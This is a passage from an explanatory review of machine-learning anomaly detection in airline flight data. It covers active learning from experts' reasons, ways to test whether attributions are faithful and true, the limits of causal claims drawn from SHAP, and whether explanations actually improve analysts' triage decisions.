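| Expert's reason | Feature the researchers built from it |
|---|---|
| Loss of separation | Whether the nearest aircraft was within 3 miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, and was neither on a parallel runway nor in the same flow of traffic |
| Large overshoot | Whether the aircraft overshot its approach path by more than a threshold, set by hand or from the flights labelled so far |
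| Unusual flight path | How far the aircraft strayed from the average path to that runway over the last 10 points, which cover 5 nautical miles |

The separation rule shows why a reason can be more useful than a verdict. The original 16 features already included the distance to the nearest aircraft and whether it was on a parallel runway. An expert can explain in one sentence when a short distance matters, but with verdicts alone, the software would have had to learn this from a few examples.

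Sharma and colleagues gave each of the 3 new features 100 times the weight of each of the 16 original ones. The new features therefore made up 300/316, or 95%, of the total weight, so the software compared flights almost entirely on the experts' three reasons.

They chose the weight of 100 after trying four values on the same August flights, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should. They also did not compare the software with three ordinary exceedance rules, one for each reason. If such rules had done as well, the benefit would have come from asking the experts rather than from the machine learning.

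### How many verdicts the software needed

The method is a form of active learning, in which software chooses the cases that an expert labels next. The software began with one significant flight and one insignificant one. It then repeatedly picked the flight it ranked most likely to be significant, received the expert's verdict and any reason for it, and updated its ranking.

Sharma and colleagues simulated this process by revealing the experts' existing verdicts one at a time. The software learned from half of the 153 flights and ranked the other half. The main measure was precision in the top five, the share of the five highest-ranked flights that the experts had called significant. The table shows how many labelled flights each approach needed, averaged over 20 runs of up to 45 labels.

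| Target | Flights labelled in MKAD's order | Likeliest flights labelled, no reasons | Likeliest flights labelled, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in the top five | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.8 in the top five | Not reached | 32 | 8 |
| 1.0 in the top five | Not reached | Not reached | 29 |
| 0.6 in the top ten | 13 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.75 in the top ten | Not reached | 34 | 29 |

Experts' reasons helped most at the start. To reach a precision of 0.8 in the top five, the software needed 32 labelled flights without reasons but only 8 with them. For the hardest top-ten target, reasons reduced the number of labels needed by only five.

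With the experts' reasons, the software reached a top-five precision of 1.0, compared with 0.57 when the experts labelled flights in MKAD's order. But software that picked the most likely flights reached 0.8 without reasons, so about half of the improvement came from choosing better flights to label. *Ask-the-Expert* (Oza, Das and Matthews, 2019), a NASA report on the follow-up project, gives 0.57 as the best that basic active learning could achieve, which makes the reasons look more valuable than they were.

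A perfect top five also leaves most of the significant flights further down the list, because each half of the data held about 13 of them. The method eventually reached a top-ten precision of 0.76, so an expert who stopped after ten flights would have found seven or eight and missed the rest.

Sharma and colleagues then tried the trained software on two other months at Denver.

| Month | Flights experts called significant | Top five: MKAD / with reasons | Top ten: MKAD / with reasons |
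|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 24 of 149 (16%) | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.40 / 0.50 |
| July 2015 | 84 of 257 (33%) | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.42 |

The July 2014 results are encouraging, because five flights picked at random from the 149 would have had an average precision of 0.16. In July 2015, random picks would have averaged 0.33, so neither ranking beat chance in the top five. Sharma and colleagues attribute MKAD's poor result to changes in landing procedures and regulations, and argue that the significant anomalies stay much the same from year to year. The top-ten figure of 0.42 gives that argument only a little support.

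### The time saved is a projection

The learning curves flattened after about 35 labelled flights. Sharma and colleagues infer that active learning would cut review time to less than a third. At 13 minutes per flight, reviewing only 35 flights would reduce the time from 33 hours to about 7.5.

The experts did not actually save this time, because they had reviewed all 153 flights before the simulation began. Das, Avrekh and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *ASK-the-Expert* that such simulations cannot deliver the main benefit of active learning. An airline using the software could not tell that the curve had flattened without testing on a separate set of labelled flights, which would take time to review too. The flights the software picks are also the most likely to be significant, and may well take more than 13 minutes each to review. Someone would then have to decide whether to leave the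 other 118 flights unreviewed.

### Why dismissals are harder to explain

Sharma and colleagues built features only from the experts' reasons for calling a flight significant. When the experts dismissed a flight, they mostly noted some of its characteristics, such as "a little overshoot" or "speed not a factor". The researchers found it difficult, and often impossible, to get a usable reason why a flight was not anomalous.

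The difficulty is partly logical, because a single loss of separation makes a flight significant, but to call a flight harmless, an expert has to be satisfied about separation, overshoot, path, speed and anything else that could have gone wrong. "A little overshoot" cannot serve as a rule for dismissing flights, because the same aircraft may also have come too close to another one.

This is a serious gap for triage because most verdicts are dismissals. At Denver, the experts dismissed 127 of the 153 flights, and the software learned nothing from their reasons.

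Some dismissals do have a specific reason, though. Under the separation rule, the distance does not count if the other aircraft is on a parallel runway or in the same flow. These exceptions work because they address one particular concern. A triage tool could similarly ask the analyst to choose a reason why each parameter that contributed to the flag was harmless, such as a frozen sensor, a late runway change or a wind that is common at that airport. "I found nothing to worry about" should be a separate option, so that nobody later turns it into a rule.

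The more serious mistake in such rules would be to wrongly treat something as harmless, because similar flights may then disappear from the list. Wrongly treating something as significant would only take up 13 minutes of an expert's time for each extra flight. It would be safer to let dismissal reasons move flights down the list without removing them, and to have someone review a few low-ranked flights chosen at random.

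Dismissing a flag can help even when the expert gives no reason, because it adds to the set of flights known to be acceptable. When Memarzadeh and colleagues trained NASA's CVAE autoencoder only on nominal flights, its precision rose by 36.8 percentage points and its recall by 27.3. But a flight is still unusual after an expert dismisses its flag, so adding it to the training data could make the detector less sensitive to dangerous flights that resemble it.

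The experts' reasons may also be worth keeping for people to read. Stephens and Oza (2025), in *Gap Analysis for the Development of an IASMS for Commercial Aviation Operations*, summarise a study of US airlines which found that programmes such as FOQA are designed mainly to capture failures, so airlines learn little about how crews cope with disruption. A note that a controller left a crew high and that the crew was stable by 1,000 feet would supply some of this information.

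### The Ask-the-Expert interface

At Denver, the experts typed their verdicts and reasons into a spreadsheet, and the researchers converted the text into features in batches. Das, Avrekh and colleagues built a program called Ask-the-Expert to replace this process.

The software lists the flights in the order the expert should label them, with the most anomalous features beside each one. The expert clicks on a flight to see plots of single features and of interacting features. A map shows the flight's path among those of other flights that landed on the same runway. The expert then enters a label and a reason, and the software converts the reason into a new feature by joining existing ones with "and" or "or".

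The program includes the map because flight data, unlike a photograph or a paragraph of text, does not contain everything needed to label it. Das, Avrekh and colleagues give this as the main difference between their program and earlier labelling tools.

Listing the most anomalous features saves the expert from searching for them, but it may also influence the reasons the expert gives. If "overshoot" is listed for a flight, an expert in a hurry may cite it as the reason, and the software will then give overshoot more weight. One precaution would be to hide the list on some flights until the expert has written a reason, and compare the results.

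Oza and colleagues report that the project moved the technology from level 3 to level 4 (laboratory testing) on NASA's nine-level readiness scale. They had proposed further work with the goal of deploying it at the FAA, the research organisation MITRE and others.

### When experts disagree

Sharma and colleagues call the labels and reasons "subjective opinions". Their two experts worked independently, then settled conflicts by reading each other's labels and reasons. The paper does not report the number of conflicts, so it is unclear how firm the 26 verdicts were. Ask-the-Expert resolves conflicts by majority vote or by passing the flight to an investigator. When two experts disagree, their vote is tied, so an airline with a small team would rely on the investigator.

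People often disagree even when many of them give verdicts. Astronomers use the same kind of active learning to find unusual objects, and *SNAD* (2026), which describes one such project, states that the definition of an anomaly depends on both the expert and the task. In *Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026), 31 volunteers had given more than 1,500 reactions by January. Only one class, stars that eclipse each other, had both enough reactions for a test and a consistent verdict of "nominal" from everyone.

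Recorded reasons at least show what experts disagree about. Suppose one expert calls a flight significant because it overshot by half a mile, and another dismisses it. If they measured the overshoot differently, they can check the track. If they agree on the half mile, they have different standards, and the airline or the air traffic authority should choose one. A majority vote would hide this difference, and the software would set its overshoot threshold according to whichever side won.

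### What "explainable" means in RESAD and SALAD

In NASA's later systems, experts give only the class of an anomaly, not a reason. RESAD (Robust and Explainable Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection) is "semi-supervised" because it learns from a few labelled flights and many unlabelled ones.

Unlike the Denver study, RESAD uses flight recorder data from an airline. The researchers took a 160-second segment from each of 30,522 approaches, covering the descent from 1,000 to 500 feet. Each segment has 19 variables recorded once per second. About 66.7% of the approaches were nominal, 22.9% had a speed anomaly, 7.2% were off the normal descent path and 3.2% had late flaps.

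RESAD converts the 3,040 readings from each approach into 256 numbers, called learned features. According to Memarzadeh and colleagues, training balances three aims: classifying the labelled flights correctly, placing flights of the same class close together and away from other classes, and keeping enough information to rebuild the original recording. In their slides, they link the word "explainability" to the clustering.

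This meaning is much narrower than an analyst might expect. If a flight falls among others that experts have labelled "late flaps", the analyst can open a few of those and compare them. But the 256 numbers that give the flight's position have no units and do not show which parameter was unusual or when.

The clustering is more directly useful for deciding which flights to label next. Flights that are hard to classify gather in a cluster between the others, and an expert's verdict on these flights is likely to be most informative. In one comparison, RESAD left about 570 of 6,105 test flights in this uncertain cluster, while a version that did not have to rebuild the recordings left about 1,350.

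SALAD, a Semi-supervised Active Learning framework for Anomaly Detection, builds on this idea. Memarzadeh, Matthews and colleagues, in *Novel Active Learning Framework for Anomaly Detection in Aviation*, compared several ways of choosing flights for experts. One is to pick those with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier divides its probabilities y among the classes:

H = −Σ y ln y

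A flight that the classifier rates 50% nominal and 50% too fast has an entropy of 0.69. A method called BALD runs the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off, then subtracts the average entropy of the single runs from the entropy of their averaged prediction. If every run gives 50/50, the result is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. If half the runs give 100% nominal and half give 100% too fast, the average is still 50/50, but the result is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69. BALD therefore ranks a flight higher when the runs disagree, because an expert's verdict would show which runs were right.

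SALAD's own strategy first takes flights mainly from the uncertain cluster, then draws evenly from all the clusters. Average accuracy reached 75% after 200 labels (0.8% of the training data) and passed 85% after 600 (2.4%). How good these figures are depends on how accuracy was averaged, because calling every approach nominal would score 67% if all approaches count equally but only 25% if the four classes do. At Denver's pace of 13 minutes per flight, 600 labels would take 130 hours.

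### Can it find a problem nobody has named?

Sharma and colleagues' software looks for flights like those that experts have already called significant. It should therefore be good at finding more overshoots but poor at finding new hazards, although finding unknown problems was the original reason for using anomaly detection. SALAD's developers tested this by giving the software five nominal approaches and five with speed anomalies, but no examples of the other two classes. The software then requested ten labels at a time, up to 800.

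| How the software chose flights | Labels until all three anomaly classes reached 60% accuracy | Path anomalies at 75% | Late flaps at 90% | Speed anomalies at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 460 | Not reached | Not reached | 440 |
| BALD | 180 | 300 | 200 | Not reached |
| SALAD's clusters | 180 | 590 | 410 | 310 |

The software learned the two missing classes much sooner with either method of seeking informative flights than with random selection. BALD was faster on the rarer classes but never reached the target for speed anomalies, which are harder to distinguish from nominal flights. Memarzadeh and colleagues suggest starting with BALD and switching to the cluster-based method later.

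The test was easier than finding a hazard that is unknown in practice. The researchers had defined the missing classes in advance, and the simulation assumed that an expert who saw the first late-flap approach would label it correctly and immediately recognise it as a new class. The two classes also made up about 10% of the data. A hazard that occurs once in 10,000 approaches would appear only two or three times among SALAD's roughly 24,000 training flights, and the software might never select one for an expert to label.

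### From prototype to routine use

NASA researchers were still developing active learning for this purpose when they described it in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* in 2021. In 2024, they explained it to members of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the pilots' union, in ALPA's *Extending the Wingspan of Data*. In that account, the trained software sorts new anomalies, but human experts still make the final assessment.

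Recent accounts describe work that is still at the research stage. ALPA's *Collaboratively Innovating Safety Today* (2025) reports that NASA is developing, testing and evaluating its analytics with the union and other partners. Stephens and Oza list machine-learning analytics as one of three research areas in a NASA programme that began in fiscal year 2024 and aims to produce a prototype safety management system by fiscal year 2028. Neither account reports an airline that retrains its detector on its own experts' reasons.

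Sharing verdicts between organisations would also require common terms. *GURU* describes a plan to align its four anomaly classes with NASA and FAA terminology. Without shared terms for the reasons experts give, one airline's "large overshoot" could be another's "late turn", and software trained on both would treat them as different problems.

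## How can one check that an explanation is correct?

An explanation of a flagged flight has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used to flag the flight, and it also has to be true of the flight. An explanation can meet either standard without meeting the other.

The simplest example of a faithful explanation that can mislead is a flight flagged because a sensor froze. Attributing the flight's score to that sensor's parameter is faithful, because the score would have been ordinary if the sensor had worked. But an analyst who concludes that the aircraft flew oddly is wrong.

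An explanation can also be true of the flight but wrong about why the detector flagged it. Suppose the explanation for the imaginary flight is that the aircraft was high 8 miles from the runway. That is true, but the detector may have had no altitude data and responded to a spike in fuel flow. The analyst would understand this flight correctly but wrongly expect the detector to catch the next aircraft that stays high.

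Software can test whether an explanation is faithful to the detector by running the detector again on altered data. But checking whether the explanation is true requires evidence from outside the model, such as the charts of normal landings that *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* used to check FlightLLM's explanation of one landing.

### Replacing the top-ranked parameters

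The most common test of faithfulness is to replace the explanation's top-ranked parameters with nominal values and score the flight again. Suppose a flight scores 600, and replacing its five top-ranked parameters lowers the score to 180, while replacing five random ones lowers it to 550 on average. The score clearly depended on the parameters the explanation named.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, use a version for models that sort time series into classes. They replace readings one by one, starting with the most important, and record the model's probability p for its original answer after each step. They then start again with the least important. The degradation score is the average gap over m steps:

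DS = (1/m) Σ (p_least first − p_most first)

If the probability of a hard landing falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in one order and to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the other, the gaps are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the score is 0.5. A score near zero means the ranking made no difference.

Some explanations can be bad even when the average is good. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran this kind of test on 30 series and found that the attributions were, on average, far more faithful than random order, but the standard deviation was about as large as the mean. If the results followed a bell curve, about one series in six would have done worse than random. An airline can run the test on every flagged flight instead of relying on the average.

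Some detectors pass this test automatically. If the score is a plain sum of squared distances from a reference flight, replacing a parameter's values with those of the reference flight removes exactly that parameter's term, so passing confirms only that the software adds the terms correctly.

The replacement value can also bias the result. Baer and colleagues found that the test often worked well for one class and poorly for another, and that the replacement methods with the best overall results often had the largest differences between classes. They suspect that models associate certain values with certain classes. For example, substituting average pitch and descent rates makes a hard landing look normal, so the prediction changes, but a normal landing still looks normal and its prediction stays the same, however good the explanation was. An airline should therefore report results separately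 for each predicted class.

### Flights that could not happen

Replacing values creates a flight that never happened, which can be less normal than the original even when each new value is normal on its own. In the two-engine example, setting one fan's speed to its average on an ordinary flight with two fast fans raises the squared Mahalanobis distance from 2.4 to 11.8.

Giving an imaginary flight a normal altitude but keeping its steep descent rate produces a record in which the two don't match. If the score changes, it may be because the detector wasn't trained on such data.

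Changing the flight gradually does not solve this. Ezzahed, Chevrot and colleagues, in *Bringing Explainability to Autoencoding Neural Networks Encoding Aircraft Trajectories*, trained an autoencoder on landings at Zurich and used it to generate trajectories between two points in its compressed code. They warn that the straight path between the points crosses regions with little data, where the trajectories may break physical and operational limits. Integrated gradients also follow a straight line, but through the readings themselves, so some flights along it may be impossible too.

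A better replacement comes from similar flights. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces a sensor's readings with those from three normal periods in which the other sensors behaved similarly. For the flight whose engines disagreed, the replacement would come from normal flights on which engine 2's fan was equally slow. Engine 1's fan would usually be slow on those flights too, and replacing its reading with the value expected from them would lower the score from 45 to about 2.3. Using the average over all flights would lower it only to 11.8.

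The match may still be poor if no normal flight resembles the flagged one. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) measures this problem by estimating how common series like the altered ones are, and by comparing the altered series as a group with real ones. An FDM team could more simply check whether the altered flight is much further from its nearest real neighbour than real flights usually are from theirs.

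### Planting a fault

Another test is to add a known fault to a normal flight and see whether the explanation names the right parameter and time. Adding 15 knots to the recorded airspeed for 20 seconds is easy, but it imitates a faulty sensor rather than a fast approach, which would also change groundspeed, pitch and thrust. A realistic fast approach would have to come from a flight simulator.

Other industries have recordings with known faults. Mishra and colleagues used data from a water-treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators, which was under attack for part of the recording, and from a computing system with 10 measurements. The table shows how many of the sensors responsible appeared, on average, in the top three. The figures for random choice follow from the number of sensors.

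| Ranking method | Water treatment | Computing system |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5.9% | 30% |
| KernelSHAP, a standard estimate of Shapley values | 5.5% | 31.1% |
| ShaTS, a Shapley method for time series | 39.3% | 91.5% |
| Replacement from similar normal periods | 53.7% | 94.8% |

KernelSHAP did no better than chance on either system. Replacing readings with those from similar periods worked much better, but it still left out nearly half of the responsible sensors at the water plant.

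Stanzione and colleagues found the same weakness in their recordings from a data-storage system. For three of the best detectors, they ranked the 171 channels by their contribution to the anomaly score. The rankings were almost indistinguishable from random, even though the detectors were good at detecting the faults. Disk failures were the hardest to locate, and a single one affected only four channels on average. The easiest were simultaneous failures of several storage nodes, which affected about 140 channels, so a channel picked at random would have been an affected one 82% of the time.

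A faithful explanation can score low in these tests. For example, an attack on a valve changes the water level, and a detector may respond to the level. An explanation that names the level is then faithful, but it scores low because the level is a symptom of the attack. Stanzione and colleagues' labels likewise cover only the components that the engineers disabled, so identifying effects on other components does not raise a ranking's score.

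The replacement and planted-fault tests can give conflicting results. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) used datasets with a simple pattern, such as a pulse or a trend, hidden in random noise. The two classes differed only in how strong or long the pattern was. The attributions located the stronger or longer pattern better in seven of eight datasets, but the replacement test often rated the attributions better for the other class. The two sets of results correlated only weakly.

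One possible reason is that a model can use moments when nothing happens, recognising a short pattern partly by the absence of a long one. A hard-landing model might similarly rely on the absence of a flare. An airline should run both tests, because an explanation that passes one may fail the other.

The timing of an explanation needs a separate measure. Mishra and colleagues combine how early a correct sensor enters the top three with how long one stays there. If an event lasts 60 seconds, and the right parameter first appears in the top three after 15 seconds and is there for 30 seconds in total, the explanation scores 0.75 for promptness and 0.5 for persistence. Its combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.6. On the water-treatment data, their method scored 0.50 and KernelSHAP scored 0.06.

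### How large is an attribution error of 6%?

If experts have marked the parameters that matter, software can compare an attribution with their labels. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* defines the attribution error for D parameters as

error = Σ |Bⱼ − βⱼ| / D

where Bⱼ is the share of blame that the explanation gives to parameter j. The label βⱼ is 1/n if j is one of the n parameters that technicians consider relevant, and 0 otherwise. The technicians found it impractical to give the relevant parameters different weights.

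The aircraft data came from a light aircraft whose fuel pump partly failed in flight. Fuel pressure, normally 50 to 80 psi, rose to between 80 and 120 psi. The building data came from a ventilation unit with a failing temperature sensor. The last two rows of the table follow from the formula rather than from tests.

| Explanation | Aircraft, 16 parameters | Ventilation unit, 12 parameters |
|---|---|---|
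| Integrated gradients | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| SHAP | 7.4% | 13.1% |
| LIME | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| No blame given to anything | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| All blame given to irrelevant parameters | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The 6.0% error for integrated gradients is only slightly lower than the error of an explanation that blames nothing. If its shares add up to 1, it put 48% of the blame in the wrong place. The error looks small because it is divided by the number of parameters. With 50 parameters, even a completely wrong explanation would have an error of only 4%. The definition requires shares to be positive and add up to 1 or less, but LIME's error on the aircraft is above the maximum possible under those conditions, so its shares can't have met them.

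The ranking of the methods is still informative, but the 448 aircraft readings all come from one fuel pump failure, so they provide little evidence about other faults. The measure also compares the explanation with the experts' labels, not with the model. If the detector had responded to a parameter that the technicians did not mark, a perfectly faithful explanation would have a large error.

### Do repeated explanations agree?

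A third check is to repeat the explanation with another random seed, baseline or method and count how many of the top five parameters stay the same. With 50 parameters, two random lists share half a parameter on average, and three or more only about once in 200 tries. An overlap of three is therefore much better than chance, but two of the five charts would still differ.

The meaning of a disagreement depends on what changed. If a new random seed changes the top five, the software probably needs more samples. A small change of baseline should also make little difference. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* proves that integrated gradients give nearly the same attributions for two baselines if they are very close together, equally far from the anomaly and equally normal.

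Baselines from different groups of normal flights can produce opposite attributions, as those from heavy and light aircraft did for the two engines. The paper treats both attributions as valid if the baselines are equally far from the anomaly and equally normal, since each shows how the anomaly differs from one kind of normal flight. When attributions disagree in this way, an analyst should ask which kind of normal flight is the right comparison.

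Agreement between two methods does not prove that an explanation is correct, because both can make the same mistake if they use the same unsuitable reference set. Agreement across detectors is also inconclusive. Mishra and colleagues tried their method with five detectors, and it put between 42.5% and 56.4% of the responsible sensors in the top three. They regard this consistency as a strength. It helps an analyst who wants to find the fault, but an explanation that barely changes with the detector may reflect the data rather than the detector's reasons. One can test this by explaining a detector with random settings. If the sensor ranking stays the same, it does not depend on what the detector learned.

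### How many parameters does an analyst have to see?

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be slow to use. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) measures how much of an explanation an analyst would need. The software reveals an ordered list of parameters one at a time, and after each one a simulated analyst estimates the probability that the case is normal. The score is the number of parameters revealed before that probability falls to a threshold, so a lower score is better.

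Suppose the probability falls to 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.08 as the software reveals four parameters. An analyst with a threshold of 0.3 needs two parameters, one with a threshold of 0.2 needs three, and one with a threshold of 0.1 needs all four. Siddiqui and colleagues averaged the number of parameters needed over these three thresholds, which gives a score of 3 in this example.

Their simulated analyst was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on cases with known answers. It had to judge a case from any combination of parameters, so they trained a separate forest for each combination, which requires 1,023 forests for ten parameters.

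Siddiqui and colleagues made more than 10,000 test sets from seven public datasets with 3 to 11 parameters each. They compared two ways of ordering the parameters. The marginal method starts with the parameters that look most unusual by themselves, while the dropout method starts with those whose removal makes the case look most normal. Each method has a simple version that scores parameters separately and a sequential version that accounts for the parameters already chosen.

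All four versions needed fewer parameters than a random order did. The marginal method was significantly better than dropout on four of the seven datasets and never significantly worse. On a separate set of network intrusions with 41 parameters, the marginal method needed about one on average.

The sequential versions made little difference with the real detector. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the detector with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, the sequential marginal method often beat the simple one. This suggests that combinations of parameters matter more when the detector is good.

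In most of the datasets, one well-chosen parameter was enough, which favours the marginal method. In the two-engine flight, however, neither fan speed looks unusual alone, so the marginal method would probably reveal both late. Dropout would put them first, because removing either one makes the flight look normal. An airline should test both methods on its own data.

The score also doesn't measure false alarms. On a harmless flight, the marginal method still shows whatever looks worst first, which could convince the analyst that something is wrong. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not help an analyst clear normal cases faster, yet clearing harmless flights is much of the work in triage. A version for FDM should also count how many harmless flights the simulated analyst wrongly judges to be unsafe.

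A random forest is also a poor stand-in for a pilot because it has no information about procedures, weather or air traffic control beyond what the data contain. The score also treats every parameter as equally easy to read. Siddiqui and colleagues say that a different type of simulated analyst might give different results. The test is an easy way to discard bad orderings before asking real analysts to try the rest.

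### When an explanation claims a cause

In *Automated Anomaly Detection and Causal Analysis for Civil Aviation Using QAR Data*, Dang, Hua and Rong (2025) trained XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, on quick access recorder data from 487 approaches. The model labels each second as normal or as one of nine events, such as a high descent rate. They then went further than attribution, using SHAP to decide whether human or environmental factors caused the event. They state that they "equate" a feature's contribution to the prediction with its contribution to causing the event.

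Dang and colleagues used SHAP to explain a high descent rate between 2,000 and 1,000 feet. This event is defined as a descent rate above a limit at those heights, so descent rate and radio altitude ranked highest. After they removed both from the chart, the leading features were flight path angle, engine 1's fan speed and its fuel flow, from which they provisionally concluded that human factors had caused the event.

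Flight path angle mostly repeats the information in descent rate. An aircraft descending at 1,600 feet per minute with a groundspeed of 140 knots has a path angle of about 6.4 degrees, whatever the reason for the descent. Low fan speed and fuel flow show that the engines produced little thrust, but not why the crew reduced it.

The categories are also biased towards blaming people. Apart from the parameters that define events and those that give the time and flight phase, the paper lists 23. Only four (wind speed, wind direction, latitude and longitude) are environmental. The other 19 are classed as human factors, even though they include engine vibration and sideways acceleration. A parameter picked at random would therefore be classed as a human factor 83% of the time. The imaginary flight would probably be attributed to human factors too, although a controller had kept it high.

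The study can support a claim about which readings its classifier used, but not the claim that "human factors caused this event", even as a preliminary finding. Its method would give much the same answer if a gust, a controller or an engine fault had been responsible.

Arrows between events can mislead in the same way. *Mapping real flight data to weighted directed networks* converts 2,342 landings into exceedances and finds 57 rules about which ones occur together. It weights the links by lift, which is how much more often two events coincide than they would by chance:

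lift = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

In the earlier example of 1,000 approaches, 165 had late flaps, 20 were fast and 18 were in both groups, so the lift is 0.018 / (0.165 × 0.020), or about 5.5. Swapping the two events gives the same number, so lift cannot show which event led to the other. The paper reasonably uses such links to look for precursors, but a reader could easily mistake an arrow for a cause.

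*Causal modeling and risk assessment of runway excursion events* (2026) makes a more serious attempt, using data from 1,345 Boeing 737-700 flights. It selects factors with SHAP, then uses a method called LiNGAM to work out the direction of the causal links. If A causes B in a straight-line relationship and the random variation does not follow a bell curve, the part of B that A fails to predict is independent of A. When B is used to predict A instead, the unpredicted part still depends on B. LiNGAM uses this difference to identify which is the cause.

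The study then estimates that the probability of a severely excessive landing distance would fall from 11.7% to 10.0% if slightly more landings had a normal bank and a normal distance from 50 feet to touchdown, and slightly fewer had a long float. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because a long float itself uses up runway. The standard form of LiNGAM assumes that no unrecorded factor influences more than one event, but a tailwind or a late instruction from a controller could affect several. The results remained stable when the researchers resampled the data and added noise, but neither check can reveal a factor that is missing from the recordings.

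To claim that late flaps cause fast approaches, an airline would first have to show that the flaps were late before the speed became high. It would then compare approaches with the same weight, wind, air traffic control instructions and speed at 10 miles. The best evidence would come from asking crews at randomly chosen bases to select flaps earlier, and seeing whether fast approaches became rarer there than at the other bases.

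A crew can test a suspected cause by flying the same approach in a simulator with and without it, since the original flight can't be repeated. For the imaginary flight, the crew would fly one descent with the controller's delay and one without. If the descent was steep only with the delay, and the radio recording confirmed the instruction, the airline would have good grounds for naming the delay as the cause.

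## Do explanations improve triage decisions or only increase trust?

An explanation can pass every test of correctness without improving an analyst's decisions. The analyst may never open it, or may trust the flag simply because it comes with an explanation. Finding out whether explanations help requires showing them to people and comparing those people's decisions with independently established answers.

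### What counts as an improvement

Studies of explanations report several outcomes that sound alike. Stated trust is how much people say they trust the software on a questionnaire. Agreement is how often their decisions match the software's output. Both can rise even when the software is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, while over-reliance means accepting wrong output. Measuring either requires knowing the correct answer for each case.

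A correct escalation means the analyst forwards a significant flight for further review, and a wrong dismissal means the analyst closes one. Time per flight also matters because a faster analyst can review more flags, but the extra speed helps little if the decisions get worse.

Suppose software flags 100 flights, and a panel of experts with all the evidence judges 20 of them operationally significant. One analyst triages the flights without explanations, and an equally skilled colleague triages them with explanations.

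| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flights escalated, out of 100 | 24 | 42 |
| Correct escalations, out of 20 | 14 | 17 |
| Wrong dismissals | 6 | 3 |
| Benign flights escalated, out of 80 | 10 | 25 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 72 |

The colleague makes 12 fewer correct decisions, despite finding three more of the significant flights and agreeing with the software far more often. A vendor could truthfully advertise both of these increases.

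Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. It assumes that each flight gives the analyst a certain strength of evidence, which is higher on average for significant flights, and that the analyst escalates every flight above a personal threshold. If the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

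d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Without explanations, the hit rate is 14/20 = 0.70 and the false-alarm rate is 10/80 = 0.125, so d′ is 0.52 + 1.15 = 1.67. With explanations, the rates are 0.85 and 0.3125, so d′ is 1.04 + 0.49 = 1.53. The colleague was slightly worse at telling the flights apart with explanations, and much more willing to escalate them.

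The first analyst could have found 17 significant flights without explanations by lowering the threshold for escalating flights. At a d′ of 1.67, that would have meant escalating about 21 benign flights instead of 25, so an instruction to escalate when in doubt would have worked better than the explanations.

Escalating more flights may still be worthwhile. If a wrong dismissal is C times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the total harm is 6C + 10 without explanations and 3C + 25 with them. Explanations therefore reduce the total harm when C is above 5, which may well be the case in safety work. But the flight operations expert then has 42 flights to review instead of 24, and less time for each.

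### The trial that nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no published controlled trial in which flight data analysts triaged flagged flights with and without explanations. *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence* (Yiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 175 studies, 93 of them on flight operations. The most common topics were accident analysis, the workload of pilots and controllers, and landing safety. The review recommends future work on explainable AI.

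Some studies address part of this question. In Li's study, four pilots judged flagged approaches using different versions of a display, but the main result was how much they agreed with each other, not how often they were right. Ternus (2024), at the German Aerospace Center, designed an advisory system to be explainable and tested it with 18 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. Those pilots made decisions during a flight, whereas an analyst reviews a flight weeks after it landed.

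The best available evidence therefore comes from other jobs, and its value depends on how closely the work resembles triage.

### Security analysts and their alerts

The task most similar to triaging flagged flights is triaging alerts in security operations centres, which defend organisations against cyberattacks. Software raises the alerts, most of them harmless, and analysts close or escalate them. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per centre, 62% of which go unexamined. An FDM analyst with a few dozen flags a month has much more time to check each explanation.

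Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24. Participants were consistently willing to accept the software's output, even when its predictions were less accurate, if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This finding only covers what people say they would do, but it is still a reason for caution. An explanation can seem relevant and well supported whether or not the flag is right, as FlightLLM's fluent account of a landing showed.

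Analysts at work may behave quite differently from participants in laboratory experiments. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories built data collection into the tools of a cybersecurity operation to observe analysts without interrupting them. In a pilot study, the analysts made little use of the explanation tools, and the tools did not improve the accuracy of their decisions. The researchers considered the deployment a failure for incident handling, although another group of cybersecurity staff showed interest. Laboratory experiments can easily miss such low use, because participants usually have the explanation on the screen and no other work to do.

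*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the largest experiment. Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft AI agent that judges whether emails reported by employees are malicious. The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each classified 25 real emails, five of them malicious.

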